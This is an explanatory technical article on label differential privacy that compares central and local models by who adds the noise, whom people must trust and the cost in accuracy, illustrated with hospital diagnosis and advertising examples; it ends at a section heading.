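# Central and local label differential privacy: who adds the noise, whom it requires people to trust, and what it costs in accuracy

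## Background: differential privacy, randomized response and privacy for labels alone

Label differential privacy (label DP) is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model or a released dataset can reveal about any single label in the data behind it. It relaxes ordinary differential privacy, which protects everything in a person's record, by protecting only the label and treating the rest as public. Companies such as Apple and Google have adopted ordinary differential privacy, and the US government applied it to its 2020 census release.

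The word "label" comes from supervised learning. Each example in a training set pairs features (attributes that describe a case) with a label (the value to predict). A learning algorithm uses these examples to fit a model, a function that guesses a label from the features. A good model also guesses well on cases outside the training set. Esfandiari, Mirrokni and colleagues (2021), in *Label differential privacy via clustering*, describe a hospital that wants to predict whether a patient has a rare illness, which is the label, from the patient's age, sex and race, which are the features. Many people already know a patient's age and sex, but the diagnosis is private. The hospital would also like outside data scientists to work on the model, since building a good one takes a lot of trial and error, but it can't simply send them the diagnoses.

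Removing names from records is not enough to protect privacy. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released state employees' health records without names or addresses. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, matched them to a voter list by sex, zip code and date of birth and found the governor's file. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes this attack, which cost $20, and gives a hypothetical example in which no individual records are published. A company with 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000, hires another person, and then announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can now calculate that the new employee earns $630,000, because both averages are exact. If the company added a little random noise to each average, the difference between them would no longer reveal the newcomer's exact salary.

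### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a way to state precisely how much noise is enough. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and call them neighbouring. A randomized algorithm $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every neighbouring pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

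The data are fixed and only the algorithm is random. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighboring datasets $D$ and $D'$, however unusual. It must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged, so when both parameters are small, no likely output can be strong evidence for one dataset over the other.

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the probability of any outcome, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. When $\delta = 0$, changing one record can make an outcome at most 1.105 times as likely at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.72 times at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 148 times at $\varepsilon = 5$. By Bayes' rule, these factors also limit how much an observer can learn. If an observer knows every record in the hospital's data except one patient's diagnosis, and puts the chance that this patient has the illness at 1%, seeing the output can rationally raise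 that estimate to at most 1.1% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7% when $\varepsilon = 1$, and 60% when $\varepsilon = 5$. A real attack may fall well short of these limits, but a limit of 60% gives the patient little assurance. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, a Google Research article by Manurangsi and Zhang (2022), nonetheless reports that values up to 8 are not uncommon in deep learning, which would allow one record to make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely.

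*Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) gives the example of a citizen named Taro, who fears that a survey will reveal her dislike of potatoes to her neighbour. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = \ln 2$, giving a false answer instead of the true one can at most double or halve the probability of any published result, so she might reasonably decide that lying isn't worth the trouble.

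The other parameter, $\delta$ (delta), is a small additive allowance. Researchers call the guarantee pure when $\delta = 0$ and approximate when $\delta > 0$. It has to be tiny because a larger $\delta$ can allow whole records to be exposed. For example, an algorithm that publishes each patient's record in the clear with probability $\delta$, and otherwise publishes nothing about that patient, meets the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$, the strictest value. Yet with 10,000 patients and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$, it exposes one patient on average. For this reason, *Private Learning and Sanitization* (Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer, 2014) describes $\delta$ as typically negligible relative to the size of the database.

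"Differ in one record" can mean two things. In some papers, $D'$ replaces one person's record with a different one, so the dataset stays the same size. In others, $D'$ has one record more or one fewer, which makes the size itself sensitive, as *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) points out. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an algorithm with parameter $\varepsilon$ under add-or-remove has parameter at most $2\varepsilon$ under replacement. Two papers can therefore report the same $\varepsilon$ for guarantees that differ by a factor of two. In a footnote to *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021) warn that their $\varepsilon$, which assumes replacement, is not directly comparable with the figures in earlier work on private deep learning.

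In every version, the guarantee survives post-processing, meaning that no computation on a private output can weaken it unless the computation also uses the original data. This holds however much computing power or outside information an attacker has, and it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Repeated use of the same data does weaken it, at a rate that composition theorems bound. If the hospital makes one release with parameters $(\varepsilon_1, \delta_1)$ and another with $(\varepsilon_2, \delta_2)$, the two together satisfy $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2, \delta_1 + \delta_2)$-differential privacy. A hundred releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ thus add up to $\varepsilon = 10$. Beimel and colleagues restate a sharper theorem, in which $k$ releases at $\varepsilon$ each give a total of

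$$\varepsilon' = \sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')} \cdot \varepsilon + 2k\varepsilon^2$$

in exchange for an extra $\delta'$ of slack. With $\delta' = 10^{-5}$, the same hundred releases come to about 6.8.

Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records at once. Under pure differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$, changing $k$ records changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$. A patient who appears three times in the hospital's data therefore has a weaker guarantee of $3\varepsilon$.

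### Randomized response

The simplest algorithm that satisfies differential privacy predates the definition by about forty years. Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed it for survey interviews, where people often lie or refuse to answer when a question is embarrassing. Warner reasoned that they would cooperate more if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer. The interviewer carries a spinner that points to "A" with probability $p$ and to "B" otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group. Warner also gives a mathematically equivalent version, closer to what later work uses, in which the respondent names the right group with probability $p$ and the wrong one with probability $1 - p$.

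No single answer can be trusted, but the total can. If a fraction $m$ of respondents say yes, Warner's estimate of the share who belong to group A is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{m - (1 - p)}{2p - 1},$$

which equals the true share on average. The price is a larger sample. For a population split evenly, with $p = 0.75$, Warner calculates that a standard deviation of 0.05 takes about 400 interviews, against about 100 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

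Warner proposed randomized response because people do not always answer honestly. He works through a survey of 1,000 people in which 60% belong to group A and one in ten of the others falsely claims to. If the spinner makes everyone truthful, the randomized survey has about a fifth of the direct survey's mean squared error at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.6$, the added noise outweighs the gain from honest answers, and the error is 3.4 times the direct survey's.

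Warner did not use epsilon, but we can calculate it for his method. At $p = 0.75$, a respondent in group A is three times as likely to report "A" as a respondent in group B, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.

For questions with more than two answers, such as which of five income classes a person falls into, Warner suggested asking a separate randomized yes/no question about each class. The form now standard in machine learning uses a single report. With $K$ possible labels, as Ghazi and colleagues set it out, a person whose true label is $y$ reports $\tilde{y}$ according to

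$$\Pr[\tilde{y} = \hat{y}] = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1} & \text{if } \hat{y} = y, \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1} & \text{for each other label } \hat{y}. \end{cases}$$

The proof that this is $\varepsilon$-differentially private takes three lines:

1. Whatever the true label $y$, the probability of any given report is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1)$.
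2. Whatever the alternative label $y'$, the probability of the same report is at least $1/(e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1)$.
3. The first probability is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the second, and summing over the reports in a set $S$ gives the inequality in the definition, with $\delta = 0$.

The probability that randomized response reports the true label depends heavily on the number of labels. With two labels and $\varepsilon = 1$, it is $2.718/3.718$, or 73%. With ten labels and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it is $1.649/10.649$, so about 84.5% of the reports are wrong. The table gives the share of labels left unchanged at a few other settings.

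| $\varepsilon$ | 2 labels | 10 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 15.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 60.0% |

A training set in which 84.5% of the labels are wrong can still be of some use. The right label appears with probability 15.5% and each wrong one with probability 9.4%, so the right label will be the most common given enough similar examples, though that may take a very large number of them. Keeping even half of the labels correct requires $\varepsilon = 2.2$ with ten possible labels and $\varepsilon = 4.6$ with a hundred.

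### Privacy for the labels alone

Label DP keeps the inequality and changes only the meaning of "neighbouring". Esfandiari and colleagues call two datasets label neighbors if they contain exactly the same examples, except that one example's label may differ. An algorithm $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-label DP if

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for all label neighbors $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of outputs. In the hospital's case $D$ and $D'$ list the same patients with the same ages, sexes and races, and one patient is ill in $D$ and healthy in $D'$.

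This is a replacement-style definition, since one label replaces another. An add-or-remove version can't be based on adding or removing whole records, because the public features already reveal how many people the dataset contains. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) and *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) instead remove only the label, so that $(x, y)$ has $(x, \bot)$ as its neighbour, where $\bot$ stands for a blank.

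Randomized response gives label DP almost for free. The hospital leaves every patient's features as they are and passes each diagnosis through the formula above once. Two label neighbors then differ in a single draw, so the noisy file as a whole satisfies $\varepsilon$-label DP. By post-processing, so does any model that anyone trains on it. The outside data scientists can fit a hundred models to the file, throw away ninety-nine and start again, and the guarantee remains $\varepsilon$, because nobody has touched the true diagnoses a second time. (Patients could equally randomize their own diagnoses before the hospital, or anyone else, collected them.)

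The usual citation for label privacy is Chaudhuri and Hsu (2011), *Sample Complexity Bounds for Differentially Private Learning*. They proved that when the data come from a continuous distribution and the learner chooses among infinitely many candidate models, a differentially private algorithm with a finite number of examples must fail on some distributions of the features, even for very simple classes of model. They considered avoiding this failure either by assuming some prior knowledge of how the features are distributed or by requiring privacy only for the labels. For label privacy, they proved a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs. They did not claim to be the first to study the problem, and they credited a 2006 paper by Chaudhuri and coauthors with an upper bound.

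Practical interest in label DP came later, in large part because full DP, which protects features and label together, performed badly in deep learning. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Manurangsi and Zhang put the best reported accuracy under full DP at 69.3% for $\varepsilon = 3$ without pre-training, while ordinary training passed 95%. If the features are not secret, much of the noise that full DP adds is unnecessary.

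Ghazi and colleagues give several examples of such cases, starting with online advertising. An advertising company knows which ads it showed to whom, but whether the person then bought something (a "conversion") is sensitive. Similarly, a streaming service knows which films it offered a subscriber, but the subscriber may regard their ratings as private. The last example is a survey that links known demographics to income, which Ghazi and colleagues describe as Warner's original motive. This somewhat overstates the role of income in Warner's paper, which discusses modesty and the fear of seeming bigoted, and mentions income classes only in an extension on the final page. *Machine Learning with Differentially Private Labels* (2022) gives the example of a university class in which the students' public attributes are the features and vaccination status is the label.

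None of these protects the features. An algorithm that prints every patient's age, sex and race but ignores the diagnoses satisfies label DP with $\varepsilon = 0$. Label DP also does not hide who is in the dataset, and patients may not want others to know that a hospital tested them for a rare illness. Sweeney's attack showed that a few demographic fields can be enough to identify the person in a record. Features may also reveal the label outright, and *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2026) states that label DP does not protect against this.

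Whether label DP is a good trade-off depends on whether the features really are public, and researchers are not always strict about this. *GOPHER* (2025) applies label DP to genome-wide association studies, which search for links between genetic variants and traits, and treats the trait as the private label and the participant's genotype as the unprotected feature. That may suit a study whose analysts already hold the genetic data, but few people would call their genome public. For cases where only some of the features are harmless, *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* offers a definition that protects a chosen part of each record. Label DP is the special case in which that part is the label.

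## Central and local label DP: the definitions and what each assumes

The definition of label DP limits what an algorithm's output reveals about any one label, but it does not specify who runs the algorithm. Label DP is central when a curator collects the true labels and adds the noise, and local when each label holder adds noise before sharing anything. If the hospital is the curator, it stores every true diagnosis, and the guarantee covers only what it sends out. If patients randomize their own diagnoses before sharing them, everyone else receives only the randomized versions.

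### The two definitions

In the central model, a curator holds a dataset $D = ((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n))$, where $x_i$ stands for the features of example $i$ and $y_i$ for its label. The curator runs an algorithm $A$ that reads all of it. $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-central label DP if it meets the label DP inequality already given,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

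for all label neighbors $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of outputs. "Central" adds only that $A$ reads the true labels. The output is whatever leaves the curator, which could be a trained model, a table of counts or a copy of the dataset with noisy labels. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, describe the common case, in which the curator gathers accurate labels and randomizes only the parameters of the trained model.

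In the local model, holder $i$ runs a randomized algorithm $R_i$, called a local randomizer, on the label $y_i$ and sends the result to the learner. $R_i$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-local label DP if

$$\Pr[R_i(y) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[R_i(y') \in S] + \delta$$

for every two possible labels $y$ and $y'$ and every set $S$ of messages. No dataset appears here, because the holder has only one label to protect. *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025) points out that local differential privacy is the same as central differential privacy for a dataset of size one. With ten possible diagnoses, the inequality has to hold for all 90 ordered pairs of them.

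The randomizer may use the features, because label DP assumes that everyone already knows them. Chua and colleagues let each holder's randomizer depend on the features of every example in the dataset. For example, when a patient's phone reports a false diagnosis, it could pick illnesses that are common at the patient's age more often, as long as the inequality still holds for every pair of diagnoses.

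These definitions suit a protocol in which each holder sends one message and hears nothing back. Chua and colleagues call such a protocol non-interactive. But a learner might also send its current model to a patient's phone, collect a noisy answer, and return a week later with a question that depends on everyone's answers so far. A limit on each answer alone would not be enough, since two answers at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ can together reveal as much as one at $\varepsilon = 1$. For these fully interactive protocols, Chua and colleagues instead bound the transcript, which lists all the learner's queries and all the holders' replies:

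$$\Pr[\text{Transcript}(D) = T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[\text{Transcript}(D') = T]$$

for all label neighbors $D$ and $D'$ and every possible transcript $T$. (They state it for pure label DP.) This looks just like the central definition, with the transcript as the output. The protocol is still local, because each holder works out their replies from their own label and the messages so far, and the transcript contains everything they send. If the holders sent their true labels to a curator, those labels would be in the transcript and the inequality would fail.

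### Local implies central, but not the reverse

If every holder's randomizer satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-local label DP and the holders draw their noise independently, any model that a learner trains on their messages satisfies central label DP with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Zhao and colleagues state this as a proposition for the pure case. To prove it, let $D$ and $D'$ be label neighbors that differ only in holder $j$'s label, which is $y_j$ in $D$ and $y_j'$ in $D'$.

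1. All the other holders have the same labels in $D$ and $D'$, so their messages have the same distribution in both cases. Fix those $n - 1$ messages at any values.
2. Let $S$ be a set of complete lists of messages, and let $S_j$ contain the messages from holder $j$ that would complete the fixed ones to a list in $S$. By the local guarantee, $\Pr[R_j(y_j) \in S_j] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[R_j(y_j') \in S_j] + \delta$.
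3. This holds whatever the other messages are, so it also holds on average over them. The full list of messages therefore satisfies the central inequality.
4. The learner computes the model from those messages and the public features. By post-processing, the model satisfies the inequality too.

For a fully interactive protocol only the last step is necessary, because the definition already bounds the whole transcript.

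Each person's noise needs to be independent of everyone else's. Suppose two patients' phones run randomized response on a yes/no diagnosis, but a fault makes them use the same coin flips, so either both report the truth or both report the opposite. Each report on its own is as private as before. But the reports agree exactly when the diagnoses agree, so anyone who sees both reports and knows one patient's diagnosis can work out the other's for certain.

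The converse is false, and a noisy total is enough to show it. Suppose a hospital counts how many of its patients have the illness and publishes the count $c$ plus random noise from the Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. The published number $t$ then has probability density

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2} \, e^{-\varepsilon |t - c|}.$$

Changing one diagnosis changes $c$ by at most 1, so it changes the density at any $t$ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The published total therefore satisfies $\varepsilon$-central label DP. The patients, however, sent the hospital their true diagnoses. A patient who is ill sends "ill" with probability 1, and a healthy patient sends it with probability 0. No finite $\varepsilon$ can cover that difference, so the messages have no pure local guarantee at all. (Allowing a $\delta$ below 1 doesn't help.)

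Patients could run randomized response themselves and let the hospital estimate the total from their reports, but the estimate would be much less accurate. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients, whether the hospital has a hundred patients or a million. With randomized response, the estimate's standard deviation is about $0.96\sqrt{n}$, which is 96 for 10,000 patients. Steinke (2020), in *Multi-Central Differential Privacy*, explains that each person has to distort their own data about as much as a trusted party would distort everyone's sum, and the variances add up. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a blog post from the US standards institute, gives the example of Apple's emoji statistics, which are collected under the local model and are useful only for the most popular emojis.

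### Who adds the noise, and what they release

The terms "central" and "local" specify who adds the noise, and so who sees the true labels, but not what the learner or the public receives. That leaves three arrangements to compare. In the textbook local case, people randomize their own answers. In the textbook central case, a curator publishes only a private result. A curator can also randomize the labels one by one and share the whole dataset, as the hospital in Esfandiari and colleagues' paper does with its outside data scientists.

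| | Holders perturb their own labels | Curator perturbs the labels | Curator trains on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Local | Central | Central |
| Who has the true labels | Each holder has only their own | The holders and the curator | The holders and the curator |
| What others receive | Noisy labels | A dataset with noisy labels | A trained model |
| Who can train models | Anyone with the noisy labels and the features | Anyone with the dataset | The curator |
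| Privacy cost of another model | None | None | More $\varepsilon$ |

In the post-randomization method (PRAM), a statistical agency collects truthful answers, changes each one at random with fixed probabilities, and publishes the altered file. *Post Randomisation for Statistical Disclosure Control*, which introduced PRAM, says that the method's developers noticed its "obvious relationship" with Warner's randomized response only after they had worked out most of the theory. According to *Connecting Randomized Response, Post-Randomization, Differential Privacy and t-Closeness via Deniability and Permutation* (2018), the main difference is that respondents randomize their own answers in randomized response, while the data controller does it in PRAM after collecting all the answers. *DP2-Pub* (2022) treats the two as mathematically equivalent, and uses PRAM when the server is trusted and randomized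 response when it is "semi-honest", meaning that it follows the rules but may try to learn what it can.

Agencies should also publish the probabilities they used, as *Invariant Post Randomization* recommends, so that outsiders can correct for the noise. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the inequality already allows for an observer who knows exactly how the algorithm works. Only the outcomes of the random draws have to stay secret.

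Malek, Mironov and colleagues note in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) that methods that train on a dataset with noisy labels leave the training algorithm intact and can treat it as a black box. Ghazi and colleagues prove that their own method, which trains in several stages and randomizes each label once, has the same $\varepsilon$ even if the learner publishes all the noisy labels and every intermediate model.

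A curator who trains on the true labels has to limit access to them. *Synopsis* (2025) describes a system that uses both the central and local approaches to find trends in encrypted messages. It allocates part of its privacy budget to a coarse, locally noised database that analysts can query any number of times, and the rest to a more accurate central store that answers only a limited number of queries in each period.

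Releasing a dataset also discloses the features. The outside data scientists get every patient's age, sex and race without noise, alongside the noisy diagnosis. A hospital that trains the model itself can keep the features in-house. Label DP doesn't guarantee their privacy in either case, and a model can leak some of them, but publishing every patient's age is a much more direct disclosure. So the assumption that features are public has to hold more strictly when the curator or the holders share individual examples.

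### When the curator runs plain randomized response

Suppose the hospital applies plain randomized response to each diagnosis at $\varepsilon = 1$ and releases the file. Its patients could have produced the same file, with the same probabilities, by randomizing their own diagnoses. Esfandiari and colleagues note that uniform randomized response is a special case of their centralized mechanism and that label holders could run it locally.

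Since the files have the same distribution, so do any models trained on them. The hospital therefore loses as much accuracy as it would in the local model. If an outsider estimates the number of ill patients from the file, the estimate has a standard deviation of 96 patients out of 10,000, whereas the hospital could have published the count with a standard deviation of 1.4. The true diagnoses are also still on the hospital's server, where an employee or a hacker could find them.

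Papers on label DP often call a method local even when a central server randomizes the labels. Zhao and colleagues classify randomized response and its relatives as local because they randomize the labels "before training". Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LabelDP-Pro*, write that all label DP methods based on randomized response operate in the local setting, and they partly attribute the methods' poor accuracy at small $\varepsilon$ to this. The term describes the noise fairly but can mislead a patient, who gets local protection only if the diagnosis is randomized before it reaches anyone else. If the hospital's server randomizes it just before training, the patient gets only central protection, while the model is still only as accurate as one trained with a local method.

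The hospital may still have good reasons to do it:

- It needs no software on patients' phones and no cooperation from patients.
- It can correct mistakes and remove duplicate records before it adds the noise.
- It needs the true diagnoses anyway to treat people, so patients already trust it with them.
- Outsiders get a dataset that they can reuse without limit.
- It keeps the option of a more accurate release from the true labels later, at the cost of additional $\varepsilon$.

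By randomizing the labels itself, the hospital gets a reusable dataset without having to reach the patients. Reusability alone is a weak reason to do this, since patients who randomized their own labels would produce an equally reusable dataset. If the hospital can train the model itself, it can usually do better by using the true labels, for example by adding noise during training. Even when it releases a dataset, it can improve it by drawing the false diagnoses from those of similar patients.

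A curator that doesn't need the true labels could also randomize each one on arrival and delete the original, so that a later break-in would expose only noisy labels. Steinke describes a related model, called pan-privacy, in which a curator that people trust now but may not trust later stores only distorted values. Randomizing on arrival falls short of local label DP because people still have to trust the curator to delete the originals, including those in backups and server logs.

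### What people have to trust

In both models, the inequality is a mathematical property of an algorithm, so whether it protects anyone depends on assumptions about the people and machines that run the algorithm. The table compares what happens when the main assumptions fail.

| What goes wrong | Central label DP | Local label DP |
|---|---|---|
| The party that collects the data is dishonest, or an employee snoops | They see the true labels | They see noisy labels |
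| Hackers break into its server | They get the true labels | They get noisy labels |
| A court or government demands the data | The curator has true labels to hand over | The learner has only noisy labels to hand over |
| The code adds too little noise | All releases are less private than stated | All holders who run the code have less privacy than stated |
| Someone learns the random draws | They can remove the noise from a release | They can often recover a holder's true label |
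| Nobody adds up repeated use | Many releases together reveal too much | Many reports of one label together reveal too much |
| The features are sensitive | No protection | No protection |

#### Trusting the curator

A NIST post says the central model assumes that the curator never looks at the raw data, never shares it, and is never hacked. If someone does hack the server, differential privacy gives no protection, because it covers only the output. A reader commented that assuming an unhackable server defeats the purpose of threat modelling. NIST replied that many of these assumptions won't always hold in practice, and that the post states them so that people can check whether they are reasonable for a particular system. That seems right, because the added risk depends on the system. A hospital that already keeps medical records may add little risk by computing statistics on the same machine,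 while a new company that gathers diagnoses from many hospitals adds a lot.

Steinke's main concerns include insiders, meaning employees and anyone else who gains physical access to the servers. Legal access is a separate problem, since even an honest curator may have to obey a court order. With a single curator, one successful legal demand is enough to obtain the raw data. Steinke suggests splitting the data between data centres in several countries, so that anyone seeking lawful access to the raw data would presumably have to satisfy each country's privacy laws.

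The curator also has to add the right amount of noise, which is hard for an outsider to check. In the example of the noisy total, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires Laplace noise with scale 10. If a programmer sets the scale to 1 by mistake, the real value of $\varepsilon$ is 1, and a reader cannot detect the mistake from a single published total.

Finally, the curator has to track the total privacy loss across releases. If a hospital publishes an updated model every month at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and the same diagnoses go into every model, the total after a year is $\varepsilon = 6$ under simple composition. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) proposes a public register of systems that use differential privacy. For systems with many releases, it recommends recording how the operator manages the total over time, when the budget resets, and whether the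 operator stops using the data after a fixed amount of privacy loss. However, a reset does not undo the privacy loss from earlier releases. If the hospital uses $\varepsilon = 1$ on the same diagnosis in each of three years, the guarantee for all the releases together is $\varepsilon = 3$, even if the budget resets every year.

#### Trusting the randomizer

The local model removes the need to trust whoever collects the data. In *Local vs. central differential privacy*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, Ted points out that the collector could even publish everything it received. But people still have to trust whatever adds the noise. Warner's respondents could see and understand the spinner, while a phone user has to rely on code, often written by the company that wants the data. Steinke notes that local differential privacy is vulnerable to compromised software or hardware at the user's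 end. Experts can at least inspect the software on their own phones, unlike a program on a hospital's server, though few users will check it themselves.

The coin flips must also stay secret, which is why Warner's respondent spins the spinner out of the interviewer's sight. If an app generates its random numbers predictably, say from the time of day, a learner who can reproduce them can tell which yes/no reports are false and reverse them, so the privacy guarantee given by the stated $\varepsilon$ no longer holds.

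A less obvious danger is that repeated reports can reveal the true label. Suppose a learner asks the same patient for the same yes/no diagnosis eleven times, and the phone runs fresh randomized response at $\varepsilon = 1$ each time. A single report is right 73% of the time, but the majority of eleven is right 95% of the time. The phone can avoid this by storing its first noisy answer and repeating it. Storing answers doesn't help when different labels reveal the same fact. If a diagnosis, a prescription and a sick note all point to the same illness, and the patient reports each at $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for the illness is only $\varepsilon = 3$. The holder therefore needs to track a privacy budget across all the labels they report, which a learner who receives only one of those labels can't do for them.

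#### Assumptions under both models

Both models assume that the features are public, and both need a stated $\varepsilon$ that covers everything anyone releases. Published figures don't always meet the second condition. Malek and colleagues say openly that their $\varepsilon$ values ignore the privacy cost of tuning hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer usually picks by trying many values. How much this matters depends on the method. If the curator randomizes the labels once, the developer can try any number of settings for free, provided that every trial is also judged on noisy labels. If each trial trains on the true labels at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, then picking the best of twenty can cost up to $\varepsilon = 10$ by simple composition. (Sharper accounting can lower that figure.)

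A stated $\varepsilon$ also means little unless we know which observer it applies to. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) discusses federated learning, in which many users train a model together without sending their raw data to the server. A developer can compute $\varepsilon$ from the messages users send to the server or from the models the server releases. The two values can differ by orders of magnitude for the same procedure.

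A simple case shows how. Suppose 10,000 patients each add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to a label of 0 or 1, and a server publishes only the total. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the standard formula, which Malek and colleagues also give, is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Each message has $\sigma = 10$, so its $\varepsilon$ is about 0.48. The noise in the total has $\sigma = 10 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1{,}000$, so the $\varepsilon$ of the total is about 0.005. Both figures are correct. The larger one limits what the server can learn about a patient, and the smaller one limits what a reader of the total can learn, as long as the reader never sees the separate messages. A company that advertised only the smaller figure would be asking patients to trust its server without telling them so.

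The same paper calls it "deeply misleading" to use label DP as a way to report small $\varepsilon$ values. The criticism is fair when someone compares a label DP figure of 0.5 with a full DP figure of 8 as if they measured the same thing, since label DP gives the features no protection at any $\varepsilon$. It is weaker where the features are public. The people whose data are used may not know any of this. *Models Matter* finds that existing explanations of differential privacy fail to give them accurate expectations, because what they should expect depends on whether the system is central or local.

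### When an organisation holds many people's labels

So far each label holder has been one person with one label, but in practice the holder is often an organisation. Hospitals, for example, usually keep diagnoses in a form that a learner can use, while patients don't. If ten hospitals want to train a model together through a server that none of them controls, each could add noise to its labels before sending anything. This is local label DP with respect to the server, which never receives a true label, but central with respect to the patients, who rely on the hospital that has their true diagnoses to add the noise.

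Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, give this in-between case an exact definition, which they call inter-silo record-level differential privacy. A silo is an organisation with its own store of data. They define it for whole records, but it carries over to labels directly. Let $D_i$ be hospital $i$'s dataset and $T_i$ the full list of messages that the hospital sends during training. The condition is

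$$\Pr[T_i(D_i) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[T_i(D_i') \in S] + \delta$$

for every hospital $i$, all label neighbors $D_i$ and $D_i'$, and every set $S$, whatever the other hospitals' data and messages are. If every hospital had just one patient, this would be local label DP. If one hospital had all the patients, it would be central.

Lowy and Razaviyayn compare the definitions by whom a patient has to trust. Under the local model, the patient trusts nobody, not even their own hospital. Under Lowy and Razaviyayn's definition, the patient trusts their own hospital but not the server or the other hospitals, and under the central model, the patient trusts all of them. They argue that the local model is often stricter than necessary here, because most patients already trust their own hospital with their records.

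That extra trust improves accuracy. Suppose the ten hospitals have 1,000 patients each and want to count the cases of an illness at $\varepsilon = 1$. If each hospital adds Laplace noise to its own count, the total has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The standard deviation would be 1.4 if a single trusted curator added the noise, and 96 if patients randomized their own diagnoses. Lowy and Razaviyayn prove that the same ordering holds for a broad class of learning problems when the guarantee covers whole records.

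The patient gives up some control, since the hospital chooses $\varepsilon$. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) suggests that each organisation should set its own value, partly because rules may differ between jurisdictions. Two patients in the same study could then have quite different guarantees, depending on which hospital treated them.

Advertising works in a similar way, except that the features and the labels start out with different parties. As Malek and colleagues describe it, the network that showed the ads trains the model, while only the advertiser sees the purchases. The advertiser can't easily train the model itself, since the network has the features, but it needs only the labels to run randomized response on its list of purchases and send the noisy list to the network. The purchases then have local label DP with respect to the network,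 but customers still have to trust the advertiser as a curator, since a break-in there would expose what they bought.

Customers lose little by trusting a shop with their true labels, because the shop has to know what it sold, just as a hospital has to know a diagnosis to treat it. But if a data broker or research company collects true labels only to add noise to them, people would have had no other reason to trust it. Calling its noisy output "local" would hide the one new risk it creates, which is that it holds people's true labels.

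An organisation also often holds several labels for the same person. A customer may buy from the advertiser twenty times, and if the advertiser randomizes each purchase independently at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the guarantee for the whole purchase history weakens to $\varepsilon = 10$. The advertiser can see all twenty purchases, so it can limit how many it reports or add more noise to each. In *LabelDP-Pro*, Ghazi and colleagues name advertising as a case that calls for user-level privacy, which protects everything one person contributes.

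*Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) studies the case where one person's labels are spread over several organisations. It treats two collections of datasets as neighbouring if they differ in one person's data at every organisation at once. If a patient's illness appears in the records of three hospitals, and each adds independent noise at $\varepsilon = 1$, the patient has a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 3$ against someone who sees all three outputs. Each hospital can truthfully report $\varepsilon = 1$, but none will know that the patient's total is higher unless they compare patient lists.

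## How label holders perturb their own labels

Suppose the hospital's patients run randomized response on their own yes/no diagnoses at $\varepsilon = 1$, and a learner receives only their reports. In a group where 10% of patients are ill, 73.1% of the ill patients report "ill", but so do 26.9% of the healthy ones, so about 31.5% of the group's reports are "ill". If the learner trains a model on these reports without correcting for the noise, the model will estimate the group's risk at about 31.5% instead of 10%.

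The learner knows the probabilities that the patients used, so it can correct for the randomization on average, much as Warner did for survey totals. But the correction adds variance, and most later work is on ways of randomizing that add less.

### The debiased loss

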